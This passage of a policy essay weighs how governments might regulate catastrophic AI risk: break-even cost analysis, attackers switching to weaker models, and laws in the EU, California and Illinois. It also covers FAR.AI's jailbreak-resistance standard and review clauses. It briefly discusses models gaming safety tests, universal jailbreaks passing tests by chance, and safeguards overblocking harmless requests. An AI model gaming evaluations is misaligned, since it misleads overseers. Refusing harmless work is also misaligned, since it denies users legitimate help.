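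Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such estimates mean anything. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they note that an insurer can price car accidents from past accidents and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but AI catastrophes have neither a comparable record nor known rules. They also think it illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They would rather make society better able to withstand harm from any source. That means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, and finding and repairing flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids to guard against hacking.

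*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary and raise the bar for justifying it: acting on anticipated harm, restricting people other than those who cause the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. The Fable 5 order had all three, while a statute that a legislature debated and passed would have at most two.

Their best argument is that defences outside the model also work against attackers who use open models or no AI at all. But these defences have the same evidence problem as AI safeguards, since nobody has measured how many biological attacks DNA screening would stop. Their objection to restricting companies for other people's crimes also doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, where a containment rule would have applied to the party responsible.

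All three camps support much the same first steps. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, transparency requirements and legal protection for researchers, all of which produce evidence. The camps disagree mainly about whether the law should require measured levels of protection and proof before release.

### A break-even calculation

A government can compare the cost of a rule with the smallest reduction in risk that would justify it. This avoids having to estimate the risk itself, at least to begin with. The White House's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4 (2003), recommends the method for benefits that nobody can quantify. If a rule costs C a year and the catastrophe would do L of damage, the rule pays for itself when it lowers the yearly probability by at least

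Δp = C / L

If a rule costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, Δp is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The rule's cost should include what developers spend and everything the public loses, such as useful answers that overblocking prevents.

The rule may not be able to reduce the risk by even 0.1 points. The median forecast that Parry and colleagues collected for a human-caused outbreak on this scale in 2028 was 0.3%. To justify its cost, a $1 billion rule would have to eliminate a third of that risk, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Eliminating the risk completely would be worth $50 million a year at the low end of that range and $10 billion at the high end.

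This partly vindicates Narayanan and Kapoor, since reasonable experts could use the same formula to reject or support the rule. The calculation is still useful for ruling out extreme positions. A supporter of a $10 billion rule must believe it removes at least one percentage point of annual risk, and an opponent of a $50 million rule must believe it removes less than 0.005 points.

Attackers who switch to another model reduce the benefit. Let d be the share of the prevented harm that returns because they do. The rule then has to achieve a larger reduction before switching is taken into account:

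Δp = C / (L × (1 − d))

The table shows the required reduction in yearly probability, in percentage points, for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| Annual cost of the rule | No switching | Half the harm returns | 90% of the harm returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points if nobody switched to other models. Without switching, the rule would be worth $3 billion a year. If 80% of the harm returned through other models, it would be worth $600 million a year, less than it costs. It would break even if two thirds of the harm returned.

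The value of d depends on which models the law covers. An attacker blocked by Claude Fable 5 can turn to the weaker Grok 4.5. Anthropic can't prevent that by improving its own model, but a law that covered both models could. The strongest developers would have to change little under such a law because they already have strong safeguards. Legislators have to compare a world with the law to one without it, so the protection those safeguards already provide doesn't count as a benefit of the law. Most of the benefit would come from the weakest models it covers.

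Open models limit what any such law can do, because users can remove the safeguards and foreign developers may ignore the law. Narayanan and Kapoor put the most capable open models only months behind closed ones. If a dangerous ability reaches open models after six months, safeguards on closed models mainly delay its misuse by those six months. That delay could help a lot against hacking, if defenders use the same models to repair their software in the meantime. It helps less against biological attacks, because new vaccines and screening systems usually take longer. A permanent law could provide a new delay for each new dangerous ability.

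Switching matters much less for harm that models cause by themselves, because an agent confined to a working sandbox can't switch to a less careful developer. Customers might switch if containment made agents slower or more expensive, but d would probably be far lower than for misuse. The break-even calculation therefore favours containment rules over misuse rules that cost the same and would prevent the same amount of harm if nobody switched.

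### What existing laws ask developers to show

The EU has the most demanding law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, test them against attacks, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), the Commission can demand source code and model weights, and can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

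A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can comply with the Act. Signatories decide what level of risk they will accept, justify it, add a safety margin, and release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. They must also make their safeguards robust to jailbreaks and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. As written, this is close to a duty to prove safety before release, but the developer sets the standard and makes the first judgement, so the code's strictness depends on how strongly the Commission's AI Office challenges them. The Act doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand or how much risk may remain.

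California rejected a stricter approach in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Newsom still agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. After the veto, he asked experts for advice, which became the California report by Bommasani and colleagues.

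The result was SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes its central requirement as a published framework that explains how the developer identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

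SB 53 makes large developers keep the promises in their frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. A company that commits to monthly red teaming breaks the law if it misses a month, but a violation is hard to prove if the company committed only to "appropriate testing". The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way of checking compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

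Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safeguards and public bodies checking the companies' claims. They concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents; until it does, the law relies much more on trust than on verification.

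Illinois addressed part of this problem in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's main innovation as an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. The audits start in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer just above the threshold.

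The auditor checks compliance, not effectiveness. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its classifiers every quarter. An auditor can confirm that all four tests took place even if testers broke the classifiers each time. The audit would be much more informative if the developer also had to state in the framework what result would count as a failure and how it would respond. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists mitigations and third-party evaluations among the subjects a framework must address, so auditors in Illinois can at least ask about those.

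Both states define catastrophic risk partly by its size. The version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That threshold doesn't set how unlikely such an event must be for release to be acceptable.

Australia's government has proposed a bill that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The bill hadn't passed by 11 November, when Mills's brief account appeared. Mills reports that neither Australia nor the EU has specified which test methods would be good enough. The US federal government has a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, and the executive order behind it rules out mandatory licensing.

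All these laws and proposals mainly require developers to assess, document and report. None specifies a safeguard, such as a classifier, or a numerical level of protection. That is sensible given the evidence, but it means a developer could comply with SB 53 while selling a model that is easy to jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a legal floor

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is one candidate to fill that gap. It lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, limited to those that at least some developers can already defend against. Version 1.0 covers popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require their own suppliers to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models and topics to test more closely.

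This approach is useful mainly because it doesn't require an estimate of harm. If two developers can stop an attack at a tolerable cost, a legislature can reasonably ask the others to do the same. Congress made a similar change to American air pollution law in 1990. Over the previous two decades, the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to set limits for toxic pollutants based on their risk, but had managed it for only seven. Congress told the agency to base its limits instead on what the cleanest plants already achieved, and to examine the remaining risk years later.

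The analogy is imperfect because a factory filter keeps working after other factories install it, while attackers will look for other methods once every developer blocks the same jailbreaks. Developers might also train their models on the published attacks and gain little protection against new ones. A regulator would need to keep some attacks secret, as FAR.AI already does, and replace them often.

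A model could also pass a test by chance. Suppose a law required that none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks be a universal jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which FAR.AI found 18 universal jailbreaks, would practically never pass. But a model for which one attack in 1,000 is a universal jailbreak would pass 37% of the time, and a developer that could retake the test with new attacks would have a 75% chance of passing at least once in three tries. The law would have to limit retakes and count all the results. It could also require more attacks, which adds little work when the testing is automatic.

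A legal version would also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests. Otherwise, a developer could pass by blocking nearly everything about chemistry. For open models, the standard would be either a ban or a formality, because testing the original model reveals little about the altered copies people may use.

A model can meet the standard without being secure, so the standard is better suited to catching developers who neglect known defences than to certifying that a model is safe. The available evidence can support that modest purpose. FAR.AI's tests covered only four developers, so governments would be wise to apply the standard to their own purchases first, and have other testers repeat the results, before making it a general duty.

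### Review dates and expiry clauses

Lawmakers who act on thin evidence can commit to revisiting the law. A review clause requires someone to reconsider the law by a set date, but the law stays in force until the legislature changes it. An expiry clause ends the law unless the legislature renews it. The European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle similarly treats precautionary measures as provisional while scientists collect better data.

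SB 53 has a weak form of review. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update parts of it by regulation, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), the final version has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature instead. The law will probably need some changes. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Those are the models attackers would switch to. The EU's AI Act schedules its general review for August 2029 and every four years after that. By then, a developer that replaces its model every three months will have done so 16 times since the duties began.

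An expiry date puts more pressure on the legislature but doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the evidence. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because politicians couldn't agree on a renewal. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a federal government that already struggles to pass ordinary laws, so an AI law with an expiry date might lapse through deadlock just as the evidence for it improved.

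Reviewers can't judge a law by whether a catastrophe has happened. If three years pass without one, opponents could say there was no danger, while supporters could credit the law. To settle anything, reviewers would need to look at something that changes faster.

A legislature could write the questions for a later review of the law into the law itself. Reviewers might compare how long outside testers took to break each developer's safeguards, how quickly developers noticed and repaired the weaknesses, how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked, and how far the best open models lagged behind the developers' models. They would need figures from before the law took effect to separate its influence from the general improvement in safeguards. Staggered start dates would help, because reviewers could compare developers already covered with those not yet covered.

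Different parts of a law could also expire at different times. A duty to test and report incidents will be useful as long as frontier models are dangerous, so it needs only an occasional review. A list of attacks that models must withstand might lapse after a year unless a technical body renews it, since an old list rewards developers for stopping attacks that nobody uses any more. A ban on release without proof of safety has the strongest case for a short expiry, because it imposes the largest burden and has the weakest evidence behind it. Its supporters would need better measurements to renew it, and developers who wanted it to end would have a reason to help produce them.
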